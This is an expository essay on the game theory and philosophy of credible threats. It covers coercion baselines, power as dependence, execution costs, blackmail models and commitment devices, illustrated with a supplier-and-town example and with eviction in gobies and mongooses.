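# Whether a More Capable Agent Can Credibly Threaten Those That Depend on It

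## Threats, power and dependence

A threat is a statement that one party will harm another, or withhold something from it, unless the other meets a demand. The theory of threats developed in the 1950s and 1960s, when economists and political scientists applied game theory, then a new field, to nuclear deterrence, strikes and price wars. Beginning in 1969, philosophers also debated at length what makes a proposal coercive. The target of a threat has to decide whether to give way before the threat is carried out, so it must guess what the threatener would do after a refusal. If it expects the threatener to do nothing, even a threat of terrible harm fails.

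An agent able to do enormous damage may still be unable to make a believable threat. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, imagines someone who threatens to blow himself and his companion to bits unless the companion closes the window. Even if the companion is sure that the explosives work, he doubts that anyone would set them off over a draught. Making the harm bigger does not help. Schelling observes that a threat of atomic destruction for small misdemeanours would deter people if they believed it, and that its only possible defect is that they may find it too awful to be real.

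Capability is what an agent can bring about, whatever it has reason to do. A credible threat also requires that the threatener would have reason to carry it out if the target refused, and that the target believes the threat for that reason. Capability still matters. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* contrasts a man holding a real gun with a child holding an obvious water pistol, who might make the same demand just as sincerely. But the essay also considers the gunman's incentives to shoot or hold fire, and notes that an agent facing massive retaliation is generally less credible than one who would go unpunished. A robber with a good imitation handgun can also make an effective threat, because people know what real guns can do.

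### A supplier and a town

Suppose one supplier serves a town. The supply is worth 100 a year to the town, which pays 30 on delivery, and supplying it costs the supplier 20. The supplier thus gains 10 a year and the town gains 70. The town's outside option, the best it can get without the supplier's cooperation, is to use poorer alternatives worth 25. The supplier now demands 20 more and threatens to cut off supply if the town refuses.

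| What happens | Supplier gets | Town gets |
|---|---|---|
| Supply goes on at the old price of 30 | 10 | 70 |
| The town gives in and pays 50 | 30 | 50 |
| The supplier cuts off supply | 0 | 25 |

A cut-off would leave the town 45 worse off and the supplier 10 worse off than carrying on as before. The supplier's loss of 10 is its execution cost, which is what a threatener loses by carrying out its threat after a refusal, compared with not doing so. If the town believed the threat, it would pay, since paying would leave it with 50 and a cut-off with 25. It would pay any price up to 75, above which a cut-off would be better for it. The town could therefore lose a good deal to the supplier by believing a threat that the supplier would not carry out.

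### Warnings, promises and offers

Schelling uses the word "threat" more narrowly than people ordinarily do, only for acts that the speaker would prefer not to carry out when the time came. Someone who points out what he would have every incentive to do is giving a warning. A landowner warns a trespasser by saying he will call the police, but threatens him by saying he will shoot. If the supplier's costs had risen to 35, it would lose 5 on every delivery at the old price, so saying that it will stop unless the town pays more would be a warning.

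People ordinarily call both of these threats. This wider sense suits the question of credibility better, because the narrow sense settles part of the answer by definition. In the wider sense, a warning is a threat whose execution cost is negative. A warning can still fail if it isn't believed. For example, a supplier whose costs really have reached 35 must convince the town that they have.

A promise is, roughly, an undertaking that the other party welcomes. Schelling found it surprisingly hard to be more precise. He tried defining a promise as a commitment that the other party can enforce or release as it likes, saw that this fails when the "promise" is an irreversible act, and finally treated threats and promises as two aspects of one conditional plan. The supplier's demand combines a threat to stop supply if the town refuses with a promise to continue it if the town pays. A town that doubted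 this assurance would have little reason to pay.

Stevens (1988), in *Coercive Offers*, proposes distinguishing offers from threats by comparing how the recipient would fare, on each course open to them, with the proposal and without it. "I will give you $10 if you do it" is an offer because it improves one course and leaves the other unchanged, while "I will kill you if you do it" is a threat because it makes one course worse without changing the other. Some proposals improve one course and worsen the other ($10 if you do it, death if you don't), and philosophers call these throffers.

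The problem is the phrase "without the proposal". Suppose the supplier announces, without menace, that the price will be 50 from January. The town has the same choices and payoffs as it did under the threat, so it is unclear whether the supplier has threatened the town or made it a less attractive offer.

Whether the announcement is a threat or an offer depends on the baseline against which one judges it. Robert Nozick's 1969 essay "Coercion", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* credits with setting the terms of the modern debate, uses the "normal or natural or expected course of events". By this baseline the announcement is a threat, because the town expected to go on paying 30 and ending up with 70, and refusing would leave it with 25. Harry Frankfurt, replying in 1973, compared the proposal with what would happen if the proposer did not intervene at all. On that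 view the announcement is an offer, because a town that refuses gets the 25 it would have had with no supplier, and a town that accepts gets 50.

Stevens thinks Frankfurt has this case right, even though Stevens's own test makes every price rise by a monopolist a throffer. But Frankfurt's baseline wrongly implies that a parent who will withhold pocket money from a misbehaving child is making an offer. To fix this, Frankfurt said that withholding a benefit amounts to a threat when the recipient depends on the proposer for it, needs it, and is asked for something unfair in return. Stevens accepts only the first condition. A debtor who will repay your million dollars only if you do him a favour is threatening you even if you can manage without the money. An employer who tells an embezzler to stop or be sacked is threatening her even though the demand is fair.

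The baseline could also be what the proposer ought to do. If a contract fixes the price at 30 until the summer, a proposal in January to raise it to 50 is a threat; if the contract has lapsed and 50 is a fair price, it is an offer. Nozick brought morality in because of the case of a slave owner who beats his slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for some task. Judged by the expected course of events, that is an offer, which seems odd. *Coercive Wage Offers* (Zimmerman, 1981) resists the moral baseline. Zimmerman borrows the case of a donor who will stop funding a college unless it admits more women. The donor owes the college nothing and asks for nothing wrong, yet he is making a coercive threat. Zimmerman also objects that a moral test turns every dispute about freedom into a dispute about prior rights.

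No single baseline gives the intuitive answer in every case, and perhaps none can. This matters less for credibility, because the choice of baseline affects what we call the announcement and whether we blame the supplier for it, but not the supplier's reasons for cutting off or continuing supply, which are still those in the table. Frankfurt, Stevens and Zimmerman do agree that the announcement puts pressure on the town only because the town depends on this supplier. If the town could buy the same supply elsewhere for 30, the announcement would be no worse than an unattractive offer.

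### Power as the other side's dependence

The sociologist Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to treating power as a trait that some people have and others lack. A person may dominate one acquaintance and defer to another, so "X has power" is an empty remark until one adds over whom. Power, for Emerson, belongs to the relation between two parties, and he derived it from dependence. How far B depends on A varies with two things: it rises with B's investment in goals that A can help or hinder, and it falls as those goals become available to B elsewhere. The power of A over B is the amount of resistance in B that A could potentially overcome. His central premise equates the two:

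P(A over B) = D(B on A), and P(B over A) = D(A on B).

Emerson declined to fix a single unit of measurement, but this example can measure each side's dependence by what it would lose from a break. The town would lose 45 and the supplier 10, so each has some power over the other, and the supplier has an advantage of 35. If the town finds an alternative worth 60 instead of 25, its dependence drops from 45 to 10 and the supplier's advantage disappears, although the supplier can still do everything it could before. The demand also doesn't have to concern the thing supplied. In one of his illustrations, a person who depends on another for love and respect lets himself be drawn into crime.

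A very capable agent therefore has no power of this kind if nobody depends on it. Suppose a second supplier has ten times the capacity of the first, but the town has never bought anything from it and never needs to. Its refusal to deliver would not harm the town, so threatening to refuse would give it no leverage.

A capable agent can hurt people instead of refusing to serve them, but they then depend on it in another way, because they need it to spare them. Emerson thought his notion of dependence broad enough to cover most of the forms of power that social psychologists had listed. A dependant, in this sense, is a party that would lose much if another stopped supplying or sparing it, because its alternatives are worse. Leverage is the ability to make another party lose something by withholding from it or harming it. Even a weapon gives no leverage over someone with a good enough alternative.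 A course handout on Frankfurt's theory, *Coercion* (2026), retells the case of a robber who demands "your money or your life" from a man wearing magic seven-league boots. The robber has no leverage, although he is still armed, because the man can leave at once without losing anything.

The equation shows that the supplier could extract up to 45 if the town believed its threat, but not whether the town should believe it. The town has a reason to doubt the threat, because the supplier also depends on the town for its 10.

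### What each side has if talks fail

Two reference points help distinguish supplying from sparing. The no-interaction baseline is how well off a party would be if the other did not exist, which is 25 for the town and 0 for the supplier. The disagreement point is what each party gets if bargaining fails, including any harm the other then does to it.

The disagreement point can lie below the baseline, in which the other party never existed, because a party that exists can attack. The gap is widest in Zimmerman's highwayman example. Had the highwayman never come along, the traveller would have kept both his money and his life, but now he may lose his life if he refuses. A supplier that merely stops delivering usually does less harm, since its absence only returns the town to 25. The town could fall below 25 if the supplier sabotaged the alternatives the town would fall back on, or if the town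 had let them decay while supply was reliable.

Bargaining theorists care about the disagreement point, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree, because it shapes the deal even when nobody carries out a threat. Schelling notes that threats work this way in the mathematician John Nash's theory of bargaining, where the threatener shifts the disagreement point but doesn't insist on any particular outcome. Suppose the parties split equally whatever an agreement adds to their disagreement payoffs. After costs, supply creates 80 a year for the two parties together.

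- If the supplier would stop delivering, the disagreement point is 0 for the supplier and 25 for the town. Agreement adds 55, the supplier takes half, and the price comes to 47.5.
- If the supplier would also wreck the town's alternatives, at no cost to itself, and so leave the town with 5, agreement adds 75 and the price rises to 57.5.
- If the supplier would grumble and go on delivering at the old price, the parties already have 10 and 70 without a new agreement. There is nothing left to split, and the price stays at 30.

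The supplier's threat is an attempt to persuade the town that it faces the first of these situations and not the third.

### Working back from the refusal

Game theorists settle such questions by asking what the parties would do at each point in the dispute. Nash equilibrium, the older tool, is too weak to settle them. A Nash equilibrium is a set of plans, one for each player, such that no player could do better by changing only its own plan. Suppose the supplier plans to cut off supply if the town refuses to pay, and the town plans to pay. Given the supplier's plan, the town does best to pay and keep 50. Because the town pays, the supplier gets 30 and never has to carry out its threat, so it has no reason to change its plan. The two plans therefore form a Nash equilibrium that depends entirely on an untested threat.

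The German economist Reinhard Selten supplied the remedy, subgame perfect equilibrium, in 1965. A subgame is, roughly, the rest of the game from some decision onwards, provided that the player who decides knows what has happened so far. Selten required the players' plans to be best responses to one another in every subgame, including those the players never expect to reach. In games where everyone sees every earlier move, one can find such plans by backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and working back to the beginning.

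The reasoning starts with the last decision, after the town has refused. The supplier can then deliver at the old price and get 10, or cut off supply and get 0, so it delivers. The town can foresee this, and it would be left with 50 if it paid and 70 if it refused, so it refuses. The supplier therefore ends up with 10 whether or not it makes the demand, and its threat is not credible in a single encounter.

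Two games in *National Security Strategy*, Slantchev's (2014) lecture notes, show how much the outcome depends on whether the challenger would attack once resisted. A challenger may start a crisis. If it does, the defender gives way or resists, and if the defender resists, the challenger attacks or backs down. The defender loses 10 by giving way, and the challenger loses 10 by backing down. If the challenger attacks, each side loses 12 in the first game, while in the second the defender loses 15 and the challenger only 1. In both games, the challenger is dangerous enough that the defender would rather give way than be attacked. The games have the same three Nash equilibria in which neither side acts at random, but backward induction gives them different outcomes. In the first game, the challenger would back down if resisted, so the defender would resist and the challenger does best not to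 start a crisis. In the second, the challenger would attack if resisted, so the defender gives way.

After a refusal, the supplier chooses between its own 10 and its own 0, and the town's 45 affects that choice only if the supplier cares about the town's losses for their own sake. Many people will feel that the threat should be stronger, because a cut-off hurts the town more than four times as much as it hurts the supplier. *Games and Decisions*, a textbook by R. Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, reflects that intuition by treating a plausible threat as one that can truthfully carry the message "This will hurt you more than it hurts me." Schelling rejects this comparison, but he accepts that the size of the threatener's own loss can matter. If there is some chance that the target will fail to heed even a firmly committed threat, a party with more to lose from carrying it out has more reason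 not to make it.

The result depends on the strong assumptions that the two sides meet only once, that both calculate correctly, and that the town knows what supplying costs. Schelling said that the assumption of rational behaviour is justified by being productive for theory, and that how well the theory fits actual behaviour can be judged later. Even under those assumptions, the threat would become credible if the supplier no longer lost anything by stopping, or if it had already made itself unable to keep delivering at the old price.

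## What it costs to carry out the threat

The supplier's threat failed because the supplier would lose 10 by stopping and nothing bound it in advance to stop. Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, studied a threatener that can't commit to carrying out its threat if the victim refuses to pay, or to holding back if the victim pays. They found that such a threatener gets nothing if carrying out the threat would leave it worse off. If carrying it out would leave the threatener better off, success depends on whether it can demand payment again.

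### A blackmailer who cannot bind himself

*Schelling on bargaining* (2005), a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, derives the same results from a game. In each period the victim chooses how much to pay, if anything. The threatener keeps the money and then decides whether to carry out the threat. If he does, he gains b, the victim loses v, and the game ends. If he doesn't, the game continues to the next period. The execution cost is −b, so b is negative when carrying out the threat leaves the threatener worse off. It is always smaller than v. Both players value a payment of 1 in the next period at δ now, where δ is less than 1.

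Take a blackmailer whose victim would lose 300 if he published her secret, and let δ be 0.9.

Suppose publishing would leave the blackmailer 20 worse off, because it would expose him to prosecution. He can always keep quiet and lose nothing more, so publishing is never his best move, whatever the victim has paid. The victim knows this, so she pays nothing, and he never publishes. The result is the same with more periods, even infinitely many.

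Now suppose a newspaper would pay him 100 for the secret, and both sides know which period is the last. In that period he sells whether or not the victim has just paid, because no more payments are coming. She therefore pays nothing. One period earlier, he expects no later payment and values 100 next period at only 90, so he sells then too, and she again pays nothing. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period, so in the first period she pays nothing and he sells at once. This is wasteful, since she would have paid up to 300 to prevent a sale worth 100.

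If there is no known last period, backward induction cannot start, and a steady payment p can keep him quiet. Suppose both expect that after any missed payment he will sell and she will never pay again. After each payment, he can sell for 100 or wait for future payments worth 9p, so he waits if p is at least 11.1. Paying forever costs her 10p and refusing costs her 300, so she pays if p is at most 30. In general, p must lie between (1−δ)b/δ and (1−δ)v.

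The Helsinki slides put the lower limit at (1−δ)b, which is 10 here, because an endless stream of 10s is worth 100. But that 100 includes the payment he already has when he decides, so only 90 is still to come and he would sell. Leppämäki (2025), in *Money Or Reputation*, finds a similar extra payment in his own model of blackmail. He calls it a blackmail premium, which compensates the blackmailer for not taking the money and revealing the secret anyway.

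In the endless game the victim may pay, but there is also an equilibrium in which she pays nothing and the blackmailer sells at once. The game also doesn't determine how much she pays within the range. Schwarz and Sonin (2004), in *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, extend the model to a weak country paying tribute to a potential aggressor. They find that if payments can change only gradually, the aggressor gets no more than it would have gotten from war. If the weak country slightly reduces a generous tribute, the aggressor still does better to accept the smaller payment than to fight, so it can't credibly threaten war over the difference.

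### Threats that can be carried out only once

Shavell and Spier stress the assumption that the threatener can't repeat the threat after carrying it out. A blackmailer can't threaten to publish a secret he has already published, so if he loses by publishing it, he can't recover the loss from the same victim's later payments. If he has only one victim, he can't recover it through a reputation for toughness either.

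A supplier that can stop for a week and then start again would lose only about 0.2 on the earlier figures, while the town would lose about 0.9. If the town responded by agreeing to pay 20 more a year, the supplier would recover its loss within four days.

Schwarz and Sonin show that a threat of this kind can extract payment even when carrying it out in full would hurt both sides. The victim pays because each refusal brings a little more harm. The aggressor inflicts that harm because the victim would stop paying altogether if a refusal went unpunished. The aggressor can also punish a refusal by creating a risk, such as a small chance of war.

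One example is the Chevalier d'Eon, a French diplomat in London who held secret letters about Louis XV's plans to invade Britain. He demanded money and permission to stay in England. Publishing everything would have made him despised in both Britain and France, and the French court thought his demands ridiculous. He then published a pamphlet with a few scraps of the correspondence and hints that there was more. France gave him an allowance and let him stay.

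Repeated stoppages can make the threat credible only if no stoppage is known to be the last. If the supplier could stop only ten times, the tenth stoppage would harm it and gain it nothing afterwards, so it would not carry it out. The ninth would then be pointless too, and so on back to the first. Even without a known last stoppage, there is another equilibrium in which the town never pays and the supplier never stops. Still, the finding that threats extract nothing when carrying them out harms the threatener fits acts that can't be repeated, such as a killing, a published secret or a wrecked pipeline, much better than a stoppage that the supplier can repeat.

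### Three parts of the cost

Suppose again that the supplier has one chance to cut off the town for the year. Its execution cost is the sum of three things:

- the direct expense of acting, including any penalty or retaliation that follows;
- the benefit it loses from the dependant, less whatever it can earn instead;
- its concern for the dependant, which is the harm done to the dependant multiplied by the weight the supplier gives to that harm.

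In the original example, the lost benefit of 10 was the whole cost.

Direct expense is the part of the cost that outsiders can most easily change. If a court would make the supplier pay damages for breaking its contract, its threat to do so is less credible. *Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions* applies this reasoning to criminal law and argues that the penalty for carrying out a threat should be much higher than the penalty for making it. If the two penalties are close, victims can see that the offender has little to lose by carrying out the threat, so they submit, and threatening becomes profitable.

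The benefit a supplier loses by carrying out its threat depends on what else it could do. Suppose it has only enough water for one town and finds a second town that will pay 35. Selling to the second town would earn it 15 after costs, compared with 10 from the first town at the old price. Cutting off the first town would now gain the supplier 5, so its threat has become credible, even though the supplier is no more powerful and the first town no more dependent on it than before.

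How much the supplier can extract depends on whether the town can bargain. If the town must either pay 50 or lose the water, it pays 50. But if it can make a counter-offer, 36 is enough, because the supplier would lose by rejecting 36 to sell elsewhere at 35. *The role of threats in animal cooperation* (Cant, 2010), a review of research on threats among animals, calls this the outside option principle, a term from economics. A party that could do better elsewhere can credibly demand a deal as good as that alternative, but no better.

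Even if the supplier can resell what it withholds, concern for the town can keep its threat from being credible. Suppose the supplier values the town's payoff at a fraction w of its own. Delivering at the old price is then worth 10 + 70w to it, and selling elsewhere is worth 15 + 25w. It prefers to cut off the town only if 45w is less than 5, so w must be below 1/9. The threat therefore isn't credible if the supplier would give up more than 1 to save the town from losing 9.

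| Supplier's situation | Worth of delivering at 30 | Worth of cutting off | Execution cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No other buyer, no concern | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other buyer at 35, no concern | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| Other buyer at 35, w = 0.2 | 24 | 20 | 4 |

The calculation assumes that the supplier cares only about the first town. If it cared equally about the second, it would also count that town's gain from the water and might cut off the first. Ill will toward a town has the opposite effect from concern for it. With no other buyer, a supplier that would give up more than 2 to make the town lose 9 has a credible threat, because hurting the town is worth more to it than the 10 it loses.

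### Paying in advance and paying on delivery

The town might try to buy off the supplier that has another buyer and no concern for the town by paying it 20 in advance, in addition to the 30 on delivery. Once the supplier has the 20, its total for the year is 30 if it delivers and 35 if it sells elsewhere. It keeps the advance either way, so the advance doesn't affect its decision, and it still cuts off the town.

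If the town instead pays 50 on delivery, the supplier gets 30 by delivering and 15 by selling elsewhere, so it delivers. The town spends 50 either way, but only the higher price on delivery gives the supplier a reason to deliver.

A stream of payments works the same way, because the threatener loses the remaining payments by acting. Schwarz and Sonin note that several medieval cities bought peace from stronger neighbours with yearly contributions. A single large payment can work if it also makes an attack less profitable. They cite a legend in which the Romans gave Attila the Hun all the city's gold, which left him less to gain by conquering it. Usually, though, a payment leaves the target as valuable as before or makes the aggressor stronger, which is one reason states fear that a concession will invite further demands.

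### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described the problem of a caring provider in a 1975 essay, "The Samaritan's Dilemma". A Samaritan chooses whether to help a recipient, who chooses whether to work. The Samaritan would most like to help a recipient who works, then to help one who doesn't, then to give no help to one who works, and least of all to give no help to one who doesn't. The recipient would most like to get help without working, then to get help and work, then to work without help, and least of all to have neither help nor work.

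The Samaritan prefers to help whether or not the recipient works. He may threaten to stop helping unless the recipient works, but the recipient can foresee that he will help anyway, and so doesn't work. The threat is empty even if the recipient has no other source of support. The recipient gets his first choice, while the Samaritan gets only his second.

Buchanan suggested that the Samaritan could hand the decision to an agent with instructions to be strict, or adopt a rule in advance and keep to it in individual cases. For example, a charity's trustees might tell its staff to stop payments after two missed appointments, whatever the staff feel about the recipient.

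The supplier with w = 0.2 could do something similar by appointing a manager who cares only about revenue. The manager would sell the water elsewhere if the town refused, so the threat becomes credible. If the town then pays 50, the owner, who still cares about the town, values the result at 40, compared with 24 before. If the town refuses anyway, the owner ends up with 20 and regrets the appointment.

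Delegating in this way removes only the concern for the town. If there were no other buyer, the manager would lose 10 by cutting off the town and would back down, just as the owner would. Delegation also fails if the owner can overrule the manager after the town refuses, because an owner who cares about the town would then want to.

### Eviction among fish and mongooses

Animals offer a useful test of the theory because, as Cant points out, they can't easily bind themselves to carry out threats when doing so wouldn't benefit them. He concludes that most of their threats are what Schelling called warnings, in which the animal threatens to leave, evict or attack when doing so would benefit it anyway. If dominant animals influence subordinates by threatening to evict them, evicting a subordinate should benefit the dominant animal.

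The coral goby *Paragobiodon xanthosomus*, a small fish, lives among the branches of a single species of coral. Each coral colony holds a breeding pair and up to 15 smaller females, ranked by size, which wait their turn to breed. For the doctoral thesis *The evolution of animal societies*, based on fieldwork at the Great Barrier Reef, Wong (2007) removed the breeding female from ten groups. In all ten, the next female in line was courting with the male within two days. In ten other groups that kept their breeding female, no waiting female courted.

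A female could in principle jump this queue by growing faster than the one above her. Wong measured 420 fish from 54 groups and found that a fish was often 90 to 95 per cent as long as the one ranked just above it. Ratios in this range were significantly less common in random groupings of the same fish. She also followed twelve groups for six months. The closer a subordinate was in size to the fish above it, the more slowly it grew, and at a size ratio of about 0.93 the two grew at the same rate.

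Wong then staged contests between pairs of unfamiliar females in a coral new to both. The smaller fish never evicted the larger when it was less than 93 per cent as long. Above that ratio it sometimes did, but the larger fish won more of these contests and was about twice as likely to evict the smaller as it was below the ratio. A dominant therefore has good reason to evict a subordinate that has grown too big, because it may otherwise be evicted itself.

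A dominant appears to lose or risk little by evicting a subordinate. Subordinates don't seem to help the breeders, so the dominant loses no help. It is also unlikely to be evicting a relative, because the larvae drift in open water for weeks before they settle on a coral. Wong argues that the energy used and the risk of injury are small compared with the benefit of removing a rival, though she did not measure them.

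Subordinates might also stay small because dominants take most of the food. Wong tested this with 28 groups in aquariums. Subordinates grew faster when they got extra food, and also when the breeding female was removed, so food shortage is part of the explanation. In a smaller trial, she gave extra food to one subordinate in each of seven groups. Some ate less and stayed below the threshold, while the others grew past it and the dominants evicted them. The trial was too small for a statistical test, but food shortage can't explain why a fish with plenty to eat would eat less.

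*Ecological and social constraints combine to promote evolution of non-breeding strategies* (Branconi, Barbasch and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar threshold among wild clownfish in Papua New Guinea. The researchers removed the largest non-breeder from each of 16 groups and introduced two strangers in its place on different days. The residents evicted 3 of the 16 strangers that were less than 80 per cent of the breeding male's size, and 12 of the 16 that were larger. Eight of the 15 evicted fish disappeared, probably eaten by predators. The experiment shows that oversized fish face a real danger, but it doesn't show that fish stay small to avoid it, because the strangers had no time to adjust their growth.

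Eviction is a less convincing threat when the subordinate is useful. In laboratory work that Cant describes, breeding pairs of a cichlid fish evicted young helpers when they had little need of help and let them return when they needed it. Cant finds little evidence in most other species that dominants use eviction to make subordinates help, and suggests that dominants gain much more by evicting a rival than a lazy helper. Dominants also have milder punishments. *Pay-to-stay drives the evolution of helping independent of kin selection* reports that when experimenters stopped subordinate anemonefish from helping, dominants became more aggressive towards them in two of the three species studied.

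Banded mongooses show that a credible threat can still fail. *Reproductive control via eviction (but not the threat of eviction)* (Cant, Hodge and colleagues, 2010) covers 20 groups studied in Uganda between 1995 and 2008. Dominant females had a clear reason to evict others, because fewer of their pups survived to independence when many females bred at once. The researchers recorded 31 mass evictions that drove out 186 females of breeding age. Pregnant females were the most likely to be evicted, and evictions were more common in groups with many females. If the threat had worked, females in those groups should have been less likely to breed, but they were not.

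Cant and colleagues suggest two reasons. First, a female could often wait until she was evicted to comply. Of 32 females that were pregnant when evicted and later rejoined their group, 25 aborted their litters before returning. Second, dominants often evicted females that weren't pregnant, so not breeding gave little protection. In their model of a group with two subordinates, restraint is stable if the dominant always evicts the subordinate that bred, and if that subordinate loses more by eviction than she gains by breeding. Restraint soon breaks down as the dominant makes more mistakes, because a female that doesn't breed may be evicted when the other one does. A goby rarely has this problem because it only has to watch the fish ranked just below it.

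### Why successful threats are hard to see

Mongoose evictions are conspicuous, while goby evictions are very rare in the wild. *Resolving social conflict among females without overt aggression* uses this contrast to argue that an effective threat rarely needs to be carried out. If a subordinate goby expects eviction and stops growing in time, the dominant has no reason to evict it. Similarly, a blackmailer who receives a steady income keeps the secret, and sells it only after failing to extract anything from the victim.

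How often an agent carries out its threats is a poor measure of how much they affect others' behaviour. A supplier with a long record of cut-offs may have customers who keep refusing its demands. A supplier that has never cut anyone off may have customers who always give way, or it may never have had a credible threat.

Cant advises disturbing the arrangement to see what happens, either by making a subordinate break the rule or by changing its alternatives. Wong did this by staging contests, which revealed a threat that an observer at the reef would almost never have seen carried out. The town could test its supplier's threat by refusing to pay, but it would lose 45 if the threat is credible.

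## How a threatener can bind itself to a costly threat

The supplier's threat fails because the supplier would still be free to deliver after the town refuses. If it had given up that freedom beforehand, and the town knew it, the town would have to choose between paying more and losing its supply. A commitment is an arrangement, made in advance and visible to the other side, that removes or penalises the option of backing down.

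### What a binding threat is worth

*Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends Nash's theory of bargaining to disputes in which the parties choose what to threaten. Each side first commits to a threat. Then they bargain, knowing that both threats will take effect if they don't agree. The 1950 RAND Corporation version derives the solution both from axioms that a solution should satisfy and from a model of the negotiation.

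If the parties can freely pay each other, they split equally what an agreement adds, as in the earlier bargaining example. Let an agreement be worth S to the two of them together, and let s and t be what the supplier and the town get if talks fail. The supplier then gets

s + (S − s − t)/2 = (S + s − t)/2,

and the town gets (S − s + t)/2. Each side has half of the total, plus or minus half the difference between the threat payoffs.

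With S at 80, the supplier gets (80 + 0 − 25)/2 = 27.5 by threatening to stop, instead of 10. It could also threaten to wreck the town's alternatives, which would leave the town with 5. Now suppose that wrecking them would also hurt the supplier.

| What the supplier threatens | Supplier's payoff if talks fail | Town's payoff if talks fail | Supplier's payoff from the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| To go on delivering at 30 | 10 | 70 | 10 |
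| To stop | 0 | 25 | 27.5 |
| To stop and wreck, at a cost of 15 | −15 | 5 | 30 |
| To stop and wreck, at a cost of 25 | −25 | 5 | 25 |

The supplier's payoff from the deal rises by half a unit for each unit the town would lose if the threat were carried out, and falls by half a unit for each unit the supplier would lose. Wrecking would make the town lose 20, so the supplier gains by adding it to the threat only if the supplier would lose less than 20 from it. "This will hurt you more than it hurts me" is therefore the right test of whether a binding threat is profitable, although Schelling rejected it as a test of whether a threat is plausible.

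Comparing the two sides' losses matters only because Nash assumes that threats bind. The committee that awarded Schelling the 2005 Nobel Prize in economics explained that cooperative game theory starts from the binding agreements open to the players, while non-cooperative theory starts from the actions open to each of them. If players stay free to choose whether to carry out their threats, the comparison no longer matters. Slantchev shows this with a simplified Cuban missile crisis in which the United States would lose 10 from war and the Soviet Union only 5. The American threat still works, because the United States would rather fight than lose 15 by letting Soviet ships run its blockade, and the Soviet Union would rather lose 2 by turning back than fight.

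Abreu and Pearce, in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, apply Nash's approach to an indefinitely continuing relationship in which the parties can sign contracts. They find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem there than in Nash's single encounter. In a single encounter, the supplier needs some other way to bind itself to get the extra 17.5.

### Removing the option to back down

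Schelling imagines a buyer who thinks a house is worth $20,000 and wants to pay $16,000. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and doesn't believe he would walk away. The buyer therefore makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. He would now walk away from a higher price, and he only has to show the seller the bet to prove it.

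The supplier could likewise agree to pay an outsider 15 if it delivers at the old price after a refusal. Delivering would then leave it with −5 and stopping with 0, so it would stop. But this means the outsider expects to collect nothing, so the town can persuade him to cancel the agreement for a small sum. Schelling concludes that such contracts mostly change whom the other side has to bargain with. They bind more firmly if the outsider is hard to reach, or if the threatener has made agreements with so many people that nobody could buy them all off.

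A threatener can also pay the cost of its threat in advance. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, analyses lawsuits that a plaintiff brings only in the hope of a settlement. Suppose a trial would cost the plaintiff 10 and the defendant 15, and the plaintiff could expect to win 2. The plaintiff would drop the case if the defendant refused to settle, so the defendant offers nothing, no matter how much a trial would cost it. If the plaintiff instead pays his lawyer a nonrefundable 10 beforehand, he gains 2 by going to trial. The defendant would then pay up to 17 to avoid a trial.

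This works because a litigant can pay legal fees early. The supplier can't do the same, because its cost is the income it would lose by stopping, and it can't lose that income before it stops. The method also depends on the law allowing non-refundable fees. Rasmusen notes that a New York court ruled them unethical because they made it harder for clients to fire their lawyers.

A capable threatener can bind itself without a contract by building a machine that responds automatically. Slantchev's example is the doomsday device in the film *Dr. Strangelove*, which will poison the atmosphere if an atomic bomb explodes on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union has not told the Americans about the device, so it deters nobody. Even a device that everyone knows about can go off by mistake, because a warning system sensitive enough to catch every attack will sometimes react to something harmless. During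 the Cold War, American bombers flew to holding points outside Soviet territory in a crisis and turned back unless they received an explicit order to attack. This made a mistaken attack less likely, but it left the decision with people who might prefer not to attack.

Greater capability also makes a commitment easier to undo. When Hernán Cortés beached his ships in Mexico, his soldiers had to fight because they could no longer sail home. An army that could build new ships overnight would not have bound itself by destroying the old ones. A supplier that smashes its pumps has committed itself only if it can't quickly repair them. The town must also believe that the supplier has kept no spare pumps and no secret override, which is harder to prove the more resourceful the supplier is.

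The town would even help the supplier look for a way out. Schelling points out that a threat has lost its purpose once the target refuses, and both sides would then gain by undoing the commitment. They may reinterpret its terms so that the refusal no longer counts as one. He therefore advises threateners to leave themselves as little discretion as possible and to tie the punishment to visible acts, even if the line they draw is arbitrary.

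Schelling argues that weakness can be an advantage in bargaining. A government that can't collect taxes may receive aid that its allies would deny to one that could. He also imagines a society in which some people belong to a sect whose members can never break an oath. If everyone knows who belongs, a member who swears to pay no more than $16,000 has made a final offer, but a non-member who swears the same thing is only haggling, however rich or intelligent they are.

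### Handing the decision to an agent

A manager who cared only about revenue would not share the supplier's concern for the town, but he would still back down if the water had no other buyer. Schelling describes an agent who would carry out the threat anyway, because his pay or business reputation depends on doing so and someone else bears the losses. If the supplier paid its manager a bonus for every cut-off after a refusal, he would cut off the town even though the supplier would lose 10.

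The agent may also have instructions that nobody can change in time. A government negotiating under a law passed by its legislature can refuse a concession by pointing out that the legislature will not meet again until the talks are over. Slantchev mentions Cold War proposals to give West Germany direct control of NATO's nuclear weapons in Europe, on the grounds that the Germans would be more willing than the Americans to use them against an invasion.

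A large organisation can delegate decisions to more people and departments, but it may also have more power to dismiss or overrule them, which would leave it free to back down. Outsiders draw on their own experience to judge whether the organisation is bound. Slantchev suggests that a dictator may not believe that Congress constrains an American president. If the constraint is real, the dictator's disbelief can cause the deadlock that the delegation was meant to prevent.

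### Leaving something to chance

Two people are in a boat, and one threatens to tip it over and drown them both unless the other rows. As Schelling says, the other won't believe him. But if he starts rocking the boat so that it might tip over, the other may well start to row. Schelling calls this a threat that leaves something to chance. He uses the word "brinkmanship" for making such threats in a crisis by deliberately creating a risk of war that neither side fully controls.

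If a threatener makes an uncertain threat, the uncertainty has to come from something outside its control, such as accidents, false alarms, or a mistake by either side. If the threatener will still be free to choose whether to act, the target can predict that it will choose not to. When the outcome depends partly on chance, the threatener only needs to be willing to risk disaster, which is much easier to believe than that it would choose disaster outright.

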